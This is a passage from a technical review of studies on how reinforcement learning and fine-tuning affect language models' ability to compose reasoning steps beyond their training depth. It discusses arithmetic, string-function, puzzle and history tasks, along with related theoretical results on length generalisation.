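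Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ordinary problems with two to five arithmetic steps. Some copies also saw worked solutions to two-part problems. They then trained all the copies with RL on problems with three to five parts, each part requiring one or two steps. RL greatly improved the copies that had seen two-part solutions but did not improve the others. They conclude that RL can extend composition but does not teach it from scratch, and describe this as "in tension with" Yuan and colleagues' result.

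| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Composed problems in RL | Two functions | Three to five parts |
| Number of RL problems | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Composed problems in the test | Two or more functions | Three to five parts |
| Chance that a random valid answer is right | Very small | 1 in 11 |

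The two experiments differ most in where RL starts. Yuan and colleagues used RL to teach pairs of functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL on problems with at least three parts. Their unsuccessful models were not trained on two-part problems at any stage. Giving those models RL on two-part problems would be the closest equivalent to Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not report doing this.

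Starting with harder problems matters because a model trained with these RL methods learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Llama already solved about 5% of three-function problems before the second stage. If those problems were all equally hard, at least one of 16 attempts at a problem would succeed 56% of the time, and two-function problems should be easier still.

In arithmetic modulo 11, a model can also earn rewards by luck. Eight random guesses include the right answer about 53% of the time, but rewarding lucky guesses does not favour correct reasoning. Such rewards may teach a model little. In another experiment in *Select and Improve*, models that had learned only to work forwards through a calculation were tested on long problems that asked for an unknown starting value. They scored 10.7% before RL and 11.0% after it, close to the 9.1% expected from guessing.

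The models' earlier training could also have contributed to the difference. Nested function calls are common in code, but the multi-part format was probably new to Qwen, which had just been trained for 20 passes on 2,048 examples in other formats. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also penalised the model during RL for moving away from its starting behaviour, while Yuan and colleagues did not. Neither study varies these factors in a way that shows which caused the difference.

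Lack of training depth is a less likely cause. Even without two-part examples, the Qwen models had learned chains of up to five dependent steps, and a three-part problem can require as few as three steps. But they had not seen a problem that carries an answer from one part to the next. They therefore failed partly because they did not combine familiar skills in a new format.

The two results would be compatible if RL only works on a model that already combines skills correctly some of the time, whether it learned to do so from pretraining or from worked examples. The missing experiment with two-part problems would test this explanation directly.

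### Training on three functions only

Models can also extrapolate when both fine-tuning and RL use a single depth. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 24 of the string functions and the same Llama model, and added rules that determine which earlier results each function receives. The model trained only on problems with three functions and was tested on problems with one to eight.

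On combinations absent from training, models with RL after supervised fine-tuning beat models with fine-tuning alone by 40.3 percentage points on average. This average includes problems no deeper than those in training. A separate comparison on four functions gives a clearer measure of extrapolation:

| Training after fine-tuning on three functions | Accuracy on four functions |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
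| RL on single functions | 14.8% |
| RL on three functions | 42.6% |

The two RL runs started from the same model and ran for the same number of steps, so the advantage of training on composed problems was not due to more RL. The comparison with fine-tuning alone is less fair, because that model had no extra training. Yuan and colleagues' comparison with rejection fine-tuning is a better test of RL against imitation.

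Kong and colleagues define depth as the number of functions applied, which can exceed composition depth. For example, f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)) applies three functions but has a composition depth of 2, because neither inner function depends on the other. Some four-function test problems may therefore be no deeper than the training problems.

Training on three functions also improved performance on single functions, by 43.7 points with RL. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on composed tasks helps with the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for composition.

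How well a model composes a function appears to depend on RL training with combinations that include it, as well as on knowing the function. When Kong and colleagues removed a third of the functions from the RL data, accuracy on problems that used them fell. Adding those functions back in single-function problems did little for accuracy on deeper compositions, while adding them back in combinations largely restored it. Yuan and colleagues tested only functions that were absent from their RL data, so their accuracies might have been higher if the data had included those functions.

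### Composed mathematics problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied the same idea to ordinary mathematics problems by making one problem depend on the answer to another. In their example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of *n* that satisfy |2*n* − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the combined problem, *X* is this sum, *Y* is 6 less than *X*, and *Y* replaces a number in a second problem. The model earns a reward only for answering the second problem correctly.

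The researchers trained Qwen3 models on either the original problems or these pairs, then tested them on chains of three problems:

| Model size | RL on single problems | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Unlike the string models trained on single functions, models trained on single mathematics problems were fairly successful at chains of three. One likely reason is that a single mathematics problem usually has several dependent steps, so models practise using earlier results. The number of source problems therefore doesn't measure composition depth, and three easy problems may need fewer steps than one hard problem. Qwen3's pretraining data are also unknown, so the experiment shows transfer from pairs to longer chains but doesn't show that the model succeeded at depths it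 had never seen.

Xu and colleagues also examined 40 cases in which the original model solved both problems separately but failed on the combined one. In 22 of them, it made an error in linking the two, such as passing on an incorrect value. After training on pairs, the model still failed in 13 of the 40 cases and made a linking error in only seven.

Other experiments suggest that training on pairs helped because the model had to find the intermediate answer and then use it. On a set of standard benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% after training on pairs and 28.1% after training on single problems. It averaged 24.8% when the researchers put two unrelated problems in each prompt, and 28.0% when they supplied the answer to the first problem. These controls used the standard benchmarks, so they don't directly explain the larger gains on chains of three.

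### The shape of a composition

Compositions of equal depth can also differ in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used RL to train Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. They represented each answer as a tree in which each operation joins two parts.

Common ways of generating puzzles favour simple sums. For example, there are 120 ways to generate A + B + C + D but only one way to generate A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). The researchers therefore chose the type of expression first and then found suitable numbers, so that all types were about equally common in training.

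The table shows how often an answer was correct when the model used a given shape, for four-number expressions whose final operation is division:

| Shape | Example | Depth | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 2 | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Complex part on the left | (A × B − C) ÷ D | 3 | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Complex part on the right | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 3 | 61% | 76% | 80% |

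All these expressions have three operations, and the models were most reliable on the balanced ones, which are shallower. The two unbalanced shapes have the same depth, but the smallest model did much worse when the complex part was on the right. The difference shrank in larger models. With subtraction as the final operation, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the complex part on the right (86% compared with 84%).

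Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to plan ahead. A model writing A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) commits to dividing A before it has written the expression in brackets. When they used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL, the models learned the shapes in a different order and did not show this difficulty, so the puzzle alone probably doesn't cause it.

The models also solved larger puzzles than they trained on. With 32 attempts, they solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number ones. But six numbers can fit into a balanced tree of depth 3, no deeper than the unbalanced four-number expressions in training. The results therefore show that the models can handle more operations, but not necessarily greater depth.

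In another test, Park and colleagues removed A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the three-number pattern, and then the longer ones. Before RL, the model could already write such expressions but rarely used them for the right puzzles. RL may therefore have taught it when to use the patterns rather than how to write them.

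### Why RL might extrapolate better than imitation

Kong and colleagues' results show where RL helped most. In this experiment, both training stages used problems with two and three functions:

| Test problems | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Two functions, familiar combination | 91% | 99% |
| Two functions, new combination | 30% | 67% |
| Three functions, familiar combination | 83% | 98% |
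| Three functions, new combination | 22% | 55% |

Fine-tuning alone was nearly as good on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. Kong and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on example solutions ties each function to the combinations in which it appears, because the examples show only some of the valid ways to reason. RL produces more varied attempts, and the reward reinforces steps that are useful in many of them. In support of this, they found that RL worked best on new combinations when its training data shared no combinations with the fine-tuning data.

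They also prove how rewards can favour a useful step. Suppose a fraction *p* of attempts contain the step, the step raises the chance of success by Δ, and the overall success rate is *R*. Among successful attempts, the share containing the step is then higher than *p* by

*p*(1 − *p*)Δ / *R*.

For example, suppose a model combines two functions properly in 10% of its attempts. It succeeds in half of those and in 1% of the rest, so *R* is 5.9%. The formula gives an increase of about 75 percentage points, so about 85% of the successful attempts combine the functions properly. If the model never combines them properly, *p* is zero and the rewards can't reinforce doing so. This may have happened to the Qwen models that had not seen two-part examples.

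However, rejection fine-tuning also selects successful attempts, so the same formula applies to it. The proof explains how a reward can promote composition, but not why RL did so much better than rejection fine-tuning.

One possible reason is that RL also learns from failures. In the widely used GRPO method, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. On a hard problem where only one of 16 attempts succeeds, the success gets a weight of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. On an easy problem where 15 succeed, the successes' weights add up to the same 3.9, so RL emphasizes the one hard success as much as all 15 easy ones. Rejection fine-tuning would train on 15 solutions from the easy problem and one from the hard problem, and would discard the failures.

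This could matter for the string functions because ignoring one of them sometimes gives the right answer. For instance, removing non-letters from "tihess" changes nothing. Rejection fine-tuning would train the model to copy a solution that skipped this function. RL would too, but it would also penalise the shortcut on problems where it gave the wrong answer. This remains a conjecture, because neither Yuan and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues tested it by training a version of RL that ignored failures.

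Imitation can still lead to extrapolation. The iGSM models extrapolated after training on correct solutions written by a program. Rejection fine-tuning used only the model's own solutions, and a model that rarely combines functions correctly produces few good solutions to copy. Fine-tuning Llama on program-written solutions to pairs of Yuan and colleagues' functions would help separate the effect of RL from the effect of poor examples. In the closest existing test, LLaMA3-8B was fine-tuned on DataAlchemy and failed at three steps, but it learned only two operations and had no separate training on single operations.

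## Reinforcement learning beyond the pretraining depth

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the data for every training stage to study how far RL can extend a known training depth. They pretrained a model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, trained it further with RL on harder ones, and tested it on problems with up to 20 operations.

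### The pretrained model

The problems resemble those in iGSM. The GSM-Infinite generator creates a dependency graph and describes it in sentences about zoos, schools or film festivals. One problem relates the numbers of different types of schools in three cities, and the solver must find how many public high schools Evervale City has. The training solutions compute one quantity at a time. Some problems, including this one, give a total and require the solver to find an unknown part, so the solution for Evervale City ends by solving 2*x* + 18 = 22.

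The model has 12 layers and 100 million parameters, about the same as the main iGSM model, and was pretrained on 10 billion tokens. Half of the problems had 8 to 10 operations, 30% had 5 to 7, and 20% had 2 to 4. Zhang and colleagues measure depth by the number of operations, which, as in iGSM, can exceed the composition depth.

A program checks whether each required quantity in a solution has the right inputs and value. The solution counts as correct only if all of these and the final answer are right. Extra steps carry no penalty.

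Judging by the paper's graphs, the pretrained model solved about 85% of problems with 2 to 10 operations in a single attempt (pass@1). It solved about 20% of problems with 11 to 14 operations in a single attempt, and about half when given 128 attempts at each (pass@128). It solved almost no problems with 15 to 20 operations, even with 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues call the range from 11 to 14 operations the model's "edge of competence" because these problems are difficult for it but not impossible.

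### Four ranges of RL problems

Four copies of the model then went through RL, each on about 200,000 problems with a different range of operations. The rewards are approximate values from the paper's graphs.

| Operations in RL problems | Position relative to pretraining | Average reward during RL |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Inside the range | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| 9–12 | Partly beyond it | 0.50 to 0.65 |
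| 11–14 | Just beyond it | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 17–20 | Far beyond it | 0 |

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range it used. The model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so RL only made it more reliable. RL on 11 to 14 operations also improved pass@128 on both harder test ranges:

| Operations in test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after | Pass@128 before RL | Pass@128 after |
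|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–14 | about 20% | about 50% | about 50% | about 90% |
| 15–20 | near 0 | 6% to 10% | near 0 | 23% to 28% |

The scores on 15 to 20 operations depend on how the researchers calculated the reward. The paper reports exact gains for one experiment, in which pass@128 rose by 42.0 percentage points on 11 to 14 operations and by 25.8 points on 15 to 20. It plots the results of the other three RL runs but doesn't give their values.

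The 25.8-point gain is the paper's extrapolation result, because the formal definition in its appendix counts only problems larger than those in any training stage. This gain depends on having many attempts. With one attempt, the model still failed on at least 90% of problems with 15 to 20 operations. The 42-point gain, which the paper emphasises, is not depth extrapolation in the full sense, because RL had trained the model on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

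### Why the range of RL problems mattered

RL failed on problems with 17 to 20 operations because the model had almost nothing to learn from. It attempted each problem six times, but its average reward was zero.

One reason the model never succeeded may be that it kept writing solutions of a familiar length. During RL on 17 to 20 operations, its solutions averaged about 280 tokens, no more than during RL on 9 to 12. The average reached about 330 tokens during RL on 11 to 14 operations, and correct solutions to the larger problems should be longer still. The model also often used the wrong inputs for a quantity, by far the most common kind of error on 15 to 20 operations.

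The lack of progress from easier problems is harder to explain, because with an average reward of 0.72, many groups of six attempts must have included both successes and failures, which the model could still learn from. Zhang and colleagues argue that RL adds new ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the problems are at the edge of the model's competence. They use this argument to reconcile earlier studies, in which RL appeared to add nothing on mathematics and coding tasks that pretraining covered well but helped on synthetic tasks that the original models could not do.

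The closeness of the RL problems to the test problems could also explain the result. After RL, the model assigned higher probability to correct solutions, with gains that were largest near the RL range and faded smoothly on smaller and larger problems. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were at the edge of the model's competence, but they were also the closest to the test range of 15–20 that produced any reward. Researchers could separate the two explanations by pretraining another model thoroughly on problems with up to 14 operations, then repeating the same RL. The RL problems would be just as close to the test problems but no longer at the edge of competence.

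Pretraining coverage also affected how far RL could take the model. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the largest pretraining problems, those with 8 to 10 operations, and then used the same RL on 11 to 14:

| Share of largest problems in pretraining | Gain in pass@128 on 15–20 operations |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.9 points |
| 5% | 10.4 points |
| 20% | 22.1 points |
| 33.3% | 18.0 points |
| 50% | 25.8 points |

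On these problems, RL produced its largest gain in percentage points after pretraining with the largest share of hard problems, although the researchers conclude that RL adds less as pretraining becomes more comprehensive. Across the shares tested, more practice near the pretraining limit mostly made RL better at extending that limit.

A similar requirement applied when the setting of the problems changed. In a separate experiment, the model was pretrained on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two operations in another. RL then covered all sizes in both settings. RL succeeded in the second setting, even at 20 operations, if at least 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but failed with 0.1% or less. This fits Krishnamurthy and colleagues' finding that their models could not learn two-part problems through RL without having seen worked examples.

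### Worked solutions before RL

Zhang and colleagues also tested an intermediate stage called mid-training, in which the model continues to learn by next-token prediction from program-written solutions. In this stage, 80% of the problems had 11 to 14 operations and the rest had 2 to 10. RL used the same mixture, and the researchers divided a fixed amount of computation between the two stages. They estimate the cost of RL on *N* problems, in tokens of ordinary training, as

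(5/3) × *N* × 6 × 2,048,

where 6 is the number of attempts per problem and 2,048 is the total length they allow for each problem and solution. One RL problem therefore costs as much as training on 20,480 tokens.

This is close to the comparison missing for the string functions, because imitation and RL use the same kinds of problem and all the solutions to imitate are correct. Using 20% of the computation for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% gave the best pass@1 on those with 15 to 20. Imitation was therefore more useful than RL at the depths in the training data, but less useful beyond them.

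The paper's summary reports that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations, but this advantage depended on the metric and the compute budget. With budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on these problems. At every budget from about 1 billion to 20 billion tokens, pass@1 stayed at roughly 10% or below. The model was still unreliable on larger problems even after training on problems with at most 14 operations using twice as much compute as pretraining.

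### Rewarding correct steps

A model can earn a reward for the right answer after making mistakes in its solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried rewards that also check the steps, again with RL on 11 to 14 operations:

| Reward | Pass@1, 2–14 operations | Pass@1, 15–20 operations | Pass@128, 15–20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70.7% | 5.6% | 23.2% |
| 20% answer, 80% steps | 75.4% | 9.9% | 27.7% |
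| 50% answer, 50% steps | 75.3% | 9.0% | 26.2% |
| Answer, but only if every step is correct | 75.9% | 9.7% | 25.8% |

Checking the steps raised pass@1 on the larger problems by about four points, from 5.6%. Part of the gain may come from training on what the test measures, since the test also requires correct steps. The paper does not report how the rewards affect the accuracy of final answers alone.

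The paper's released data may conflict with this result. *Reproduction logbook* (2026), an audit for a reproducibility challenge, reports a table from that data in which checking the steps reduces shortcuts on the hardest problems but lowers pass@128 from 42.8% to 3.1% or less. The table may come from a different experiment, because its answer-only score is far from the paper's 23.2%. The audit involved no new training, and until someone repeats the training, the benefit of checking steps is less certain than the paper suggests.

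### Why the iGSM models went further

The iGSM models needed no RL to extrapolate. After training on up to 15 operations, they solved about 92% of problems with 20. The model of Zhang and colleagues, pretrained on up to 10 operations, solved only about 20% of problems with 11 to 14 in one attempt. The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
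| Pretraining tokens | 10 billion | About 39 or 52 billion |
| Most common problem sizes | Near the training limit | Well below the limit |
| Numbers | Ordinary arithmetic | Remainders after division by 23 |
| Solving for an unknown | In some problems | Never |
| Text length in tests | Not matched to training | Similar to training |
| Longest text in training | 2,048 tokens | 768 or 1,024 tokens |
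| Scoring | Answer and all required steps | All steps |

The counts of operations may not be equivalent either, because iGSM also counts steps that only copy a number from the problem.

Scoring can't account for much of the gap, since both studies require correct steps. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of problem sizes within their own setup and found that their model did better with more problems near the training limit. That result would predict weaker extrapolation from the iGSM models, which saw few such problems, yet they extrapolated further. Neither study isolates the effects of the other differences in the table.

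The amount of training is a plausible cause, because the smaller training run left the model less accurate even within its training range, where it solved about 85% of problems, compared with 99% for the iGSM models at their training limit. But compounding errors alone would not explain the drop beyond that range. If the error rate per operation had stayed constant, the model should still have solved roughly 70% of problems with 11 to 14 operations.

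This comparison shows that the edge of competence is not at a fixed multiple of the training depth, so researchers have to measure it for each model before choosing RL problems. For an iGSM model trained on up to 15 operations, 20-operation problems would probably be too easy to leave RL much room for improvement.

### Adding depths to RL one at a time

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) varied the RL training depths, starting each time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their questions are about the dates of historical events. In one, the model has to put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of World War I in chronological order.

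Yu and colleagues assign this question a depth of 4 because it requires four dates. But the model can recall each date without knowing the others, so the composition depth is lower. The experiment mainly tests whether a model can combine more facts rather than follow a longer chain of dependent steps.

The researchers scored only questions for which the model reliably recalled each fact across several wordings and answered every sub-question correctly, to separate failure to combine facts from missing knowledge. The table gives the share of these questions that the model still got wrong. Results at depths 4, 6 and 8 also include some questions with 7, 9 and 11 facts, respectively.

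| Depths in RL | Training budget | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2, 4 | Small | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4, 6 | Small | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 | Large | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Large | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence that it matters which depths the RL data covers. With the same training settings, adding depth 8 to the data halved the failure rate at that depth. Training harder on depths up to 6 greatly reduced failures at those depths but barely helped at depth 8.

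Yu and colleagues report that the gain on held-out depths was 0.21 times the gain on trained ones, but they do not explain how they calculated this. The ratio varies with the training depths. Dividing the average gain on held-out depths by the average gain on trained depths gives 0.50 for the model trained on depths 2 and 4. For the models trained on depths 2, 4 and 6, it gives 0.16 with the small budget and 0.22 with the large one. The first ratio is higher mainly because that model improved by 19.5 points at held-out depth 6, the next depth in the series.

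Few depth-8 questions passed the knowledge checks, only 37 for the original model, so its 6.9-point gap from the model trained on depths 2 and 4 amounts to between two and three questions. Another table in the paper gives different scores for the small-budget model trained on depths 2, 4 and 6, with the model doing slightly worse than the original at depth 8. The evidence is therefore consistent with no transfer from depth 6 to depth 8.

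Some of the gains on trained depths may also come from memorisation. The three training sets have 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly the numbers that the benchmark contains at those depths, and the paper does not describe a separate test set, so the models may have been tested on the same questions they trained on. Memorisation would make learning at the trained depths look better than it was and transfer to deeper questions look worse by comparison.

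### Do the small adapters explain the weak transfer?

Yu and colleagues trained only small adapters, sets of extra parameters that RL adjusts while the model's original weights stay fixed. They acknowledge that training the whole model might improve transfer. The large budget doubled both the size of the adapter and the number of passes through the data, so its benefit can't be attributed to either change alone.

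Adapters of the same size improved performance at depth 8 when the training data included that depth, so lack of capacity can't fully explain why they failed to improve it after training on depths up to 6. A small adapter could still make it easier to learn answers for particular depths than to learn a method that works at all of them. Testing that would require training the whole model on the same data.

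The amount of data may be a more serious limitation. Yu and colleagues used at most 300 questions, built from only 79 historical facts, while Yuan and colleagues used 50,000 string problems and Zhang and colleagues used about 200,000 arithmetic problems. An experiment with many more facts and separate test questions would give a fairer estimate of transfer between depths.

Even with far more data, though, Zhang and colleagues found limited transfer when the model had only one attempt. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@1 by roughly 30 points in that range but by only 6 to 10 points on problems with 15 to 20. That is a fifth to a third of the gain in the trained range, close to the ratio of 0.21 in *Composition Collapse*. For pass@128 the ratio is much higher, about 0.6, so estimates of transfer also depend on how many attempts the model gets.

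Written reasoning may matter more than the choice of adapter on the history questions. The model in the RL experiments was prompted for only one to four sentences of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let a different model, Qwen3-8B, reason at length without additional training, it failed on 28.6% of questions at depth 4, 18.8% at depth 6 and 23.1% at depth 8. Without long reasoning, its failure rate rose from 56.8% at depth 4 to 92.3% at depth 8. These percentages come from small numbers of questions, but they suggest that much of the difficulty at greater depths came from writing too little to work through the facts.

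## Proofs and predictions about when extrapolation occurs

Yao and colleagues proved a bound linking hops to layers, but it concerns what a transformer can compute, not what it learns. Zhao and colleagues' total variation bound does concern learning, but it is uninformative when all the test problems are new. Several other theorems predict when training on short problems will produce a method that works on longer ones. They all assume simplified models or learning procedures, so experiments are needed to show whether the predictions hold for transformers trained in the usual way.

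### Why reinforcement learning needs easy examples

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proved such a theorem and tested it on the same task. Each problem lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. With chains of four points, the links might be A→B, B→C, C→D and P→Q, Q→R, R→S. The direct solution from A is to write B, C, D, which takes three steps, while starting from C takes only one. Each link is a single token, so the input has seven tokens in both cases, and composition depth can vary without changing input length.

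The model may take indirect steps before it answers. The software stops it when it writes the last point of either chain, and the model receives a reward if that point is correct.

The theorem depends on what fraction of training problems are easy. The *s*-simplicity mass of a training set is the probability that a problem starts at most *s* steps from the end of its chain. If problems are equally likely to start one, two, three or four steps from the end, the 2-simplicity mass is 0.5 and the 4-simplicity mass is 1.

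Suppose a share *c* of the problems need at most *s* steps, where *s* stays fixed as the chain length *n* grows, and any others need more than a fixed fraction of *n* steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that after training time proportional to *n*²/(*cε*²), the model moves forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − *ε* at every step, from any starting point. The guarantee applies to each step separately, so errors can still accumulate over a long chain.

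If every training problem needs more than a fixed fraction of *n* steps, the model's outputs barely change, even after training time that grows exponentially with *n*. This is because an untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point, often on the other chain, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it jumps on 10% of its steps, it can solve at most 83% of four-step problems and 50.3% of 50-step problems. Getting slightly better at moving forward raises the reward on short problems but has almost no effect on long ones. About half of the attempts at long problems still earn a reward by luck, as with guesses in arithmetic modulo 11.

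The proof covers a one-layer transformer with no position encoding and a simplified form of attention. Training adjusts only the attention weights and uses exact averages instead of sampled attempts. The model must start with a slight preference for moving forward, which stands in for pretraining.

The experiment dropped most of these simplifications. Chains had 12 points, and all the training problems needed one to four steps. The model solved every test problem by the direct route, on test sets of up to 4, 8 and 11 steps. A model trained on problems of every length from 1 to 11 steps did slightly worse, getting 99.3% correct and solving 94.2% by the direct route.

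The task makes extrapolation easy in two ways. Points appear at random positions in the chains, so short training problems can include every possible link, and deeper problems only repeat familiar steps. The software also determines when to stop, so the model can't fail by writing a fixed number of steps, as the DataAlchemy models did.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then used RL on pretrained models, with problems made of shuffled equations modulo 2. Every problem had 15 variables, and depth was the length of the longest chain of equations leading to the answer. All test problems had depth 14, and guessing would score 50%.

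| Depths in RL | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Models trained with RL on depths 1 to 9 did far better at depth 14 than models trained on depth 14 itself. The models' pretraining data are unknown, so depth 14 may not have been new to them, but the comparison between RL training sets is still valid.

One result doesn't fit the theorem, which allows every training problem to be easy. In the experiments with pretrained models, the models needed easy training problems to solve the hardest ones, but training on only very simple problems wasn't enough.

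The same pattern appeared in the arithmetic model that Zhang, Neubig and Yue had pretrained on up to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, it solved 43.2% of 20-operation problems after RL on only problems of that length, and 78.7% after RL on problems with 10 to 17 operations. These scores are based only on final answers, so they aren't comparable with the earlier scores that also required correct steps.

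### Finding the right clause in a longer problem

In supervised training, the model doesn't have to discover correct solutions by itself. Huang and colleagues asked how far it can extend the steps it learns from them. Their tasks involve state tracking, in which a series of actions changes a state. For example, a dial might have six positions, numbered 0 to 5:

- b = turn a by 3
- c = turn b by 4
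- a = 1

The model writes b = 4 and then c = 2, because turning 4 places from 4 goes past 0 to 2. For each step, attention has to find two clauses, one with the next action and one with the current value. A small network then applies the action. The network does the same computation at any problem length, but longer problems have more irrelevant clauses for attention to filter out.

Suppose that a fraction *e* of the attention goes to irrelevant clauses in a two-step problem. Leaving out constant factors, the proof bounds this fraction in a problem of *L* steps by

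*L* / (*L* + 1/*e*).

With *e* = 0.001, the bound is 1% at 10 steps, 9% at 100 and 50% at 1,000. With *e* = 0.01, it reaches 50% at 100 steps. How far the model extrapolates therefore depends on how sharply training has focused its attention.

That focus depends on the algebra of the actions. On the dial, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. The second task tracks one of five items as they are shuffled, and 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move an item from one place to another, such as from first to third. For tasks like the dial, Huang and colleagues proved that training on one and two steps is enough to solve problems of up to about *dᶜ* steps, where *d* is the size of the vocabulary and *c* is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. For shuffles, the proof guarantees extrapolation only up to twice the training length.

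They attribute the difference to distractors, irrelevant clauses whose action happens to give the right result. Attending to a distractor still gives the right answer in training, so training does less to focus the model's attention on the right clause. But a random action gives the right result one time in five with these shuffles and one time in six on the dial, so the number of distractors can't account for much of the difference in the experiments. The proof also shows that, with shuffles, the small network learns to give unequal weight to the action and the current value, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two clauses.

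The theorem for shuffles guarantees success up to double the training length but doesn't prove failure beyond it. The evidence for a limit comes from experiments. Models trained only on five-step problems were nearly perfect on the dial task at up to 160 steps, but extrapolated much less far on shuffles. Attention to the clause with the next action also weakened in longer shuffle problems, as the theory predicts.

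The dial result shows that a transformer can extrapolate to 32 times its training length after training on a single length. The DataAlchemy models, also trained on a single length, could not extrapolate by even one step. Two differences probably helped the dial model. It has no position encoding, and it still found clauses by their variable names when Huang and colleagues moved them around. Its vocabulary also has no end marker, so it could not learn to stop after five steps.

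Training the model on its own solutions extended the limit for shuffles. A model trained on five-step problems solved ten-step ones, and its solutions became the training data for the next stage. Repeating this at 20 and 40 steps produced a model that matched the dial results up to 160 steps. Huang and colleagues proved that each stage can double the solvable length until the problem uses every variable name. The method works because the model is still almost always right at twice its training length, so the next stage trains on few mistakes.

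The theorems assume a one-layer transformer and a vocabulary that grows without limit. They also assume that the model learns the actions before the attention, and that most of the attention weights stay at zero. Pretrained language models meet none of these conditions.

### Short programs as a guide to length generalization

These two theories each cover a narrow family of tasks. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule for many tasks, based on a programming language called RASP. RASP's operations match what a transformer can do, such as applying a function to every token or gathering information from earlier tokens that meet a condition. Programs can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The paper's version, RASP-L, also restricts how programs can use positions, and each line of a program needs at most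 one layer.

According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to handle longer problems than it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer problems.

Counting is an example. Given 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. A short program can choose each token:

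1. Find the two given numbers.
2. If nothing has been written yet, write the first number.
3. If the last number written equals the second given number, write the end marker.
4. Otherwise, write the next number up.

These rules do not depend on the length of the sequence. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100, and those trained on up to 60 were nearly perfect on 150. The training sequences started and ended anywhere between 0 and 155, so the models had been trained on counting through the whole range, though never in one long sequence. Unlike the chain and dial tasks, counting also requires the model to determine when to stop.

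A small change to the copying task can reverse the prediction. To copy "c a d b", a model can find the symbol it has just written in the original and write the one after it. With repeated symbols, as in "a b a c", this rule is ambiguous because different symbols follow the two *a*'s. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists copying distinct symbols, sorting and finding the most common symbol among the tasks on which models extrapolate to longer inputs. Models do not extrapolate on copying with repeats, ordinary addition or parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s). Zhou and colleagues got models to extrapolate on addition and parity by changing the format so that a short program could solve each task.

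The requirement for varied data also fits the DataAlchemy failures, since a program that always writes two steps fits all of that training data.

The conjecture is hard to test strictly, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to predict results, not as a claim that trained models contain such programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn, since a large, randomly initialised transformer mixes many computations at once.

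*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves a formal version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner picks a transformer that is nearly the simplest of those that give the right output on all inputs of up to *n*/2 tokens. Simplicity is measured by the number of layers and attention heads, the size of the weights and how much attention depends on distant positions.

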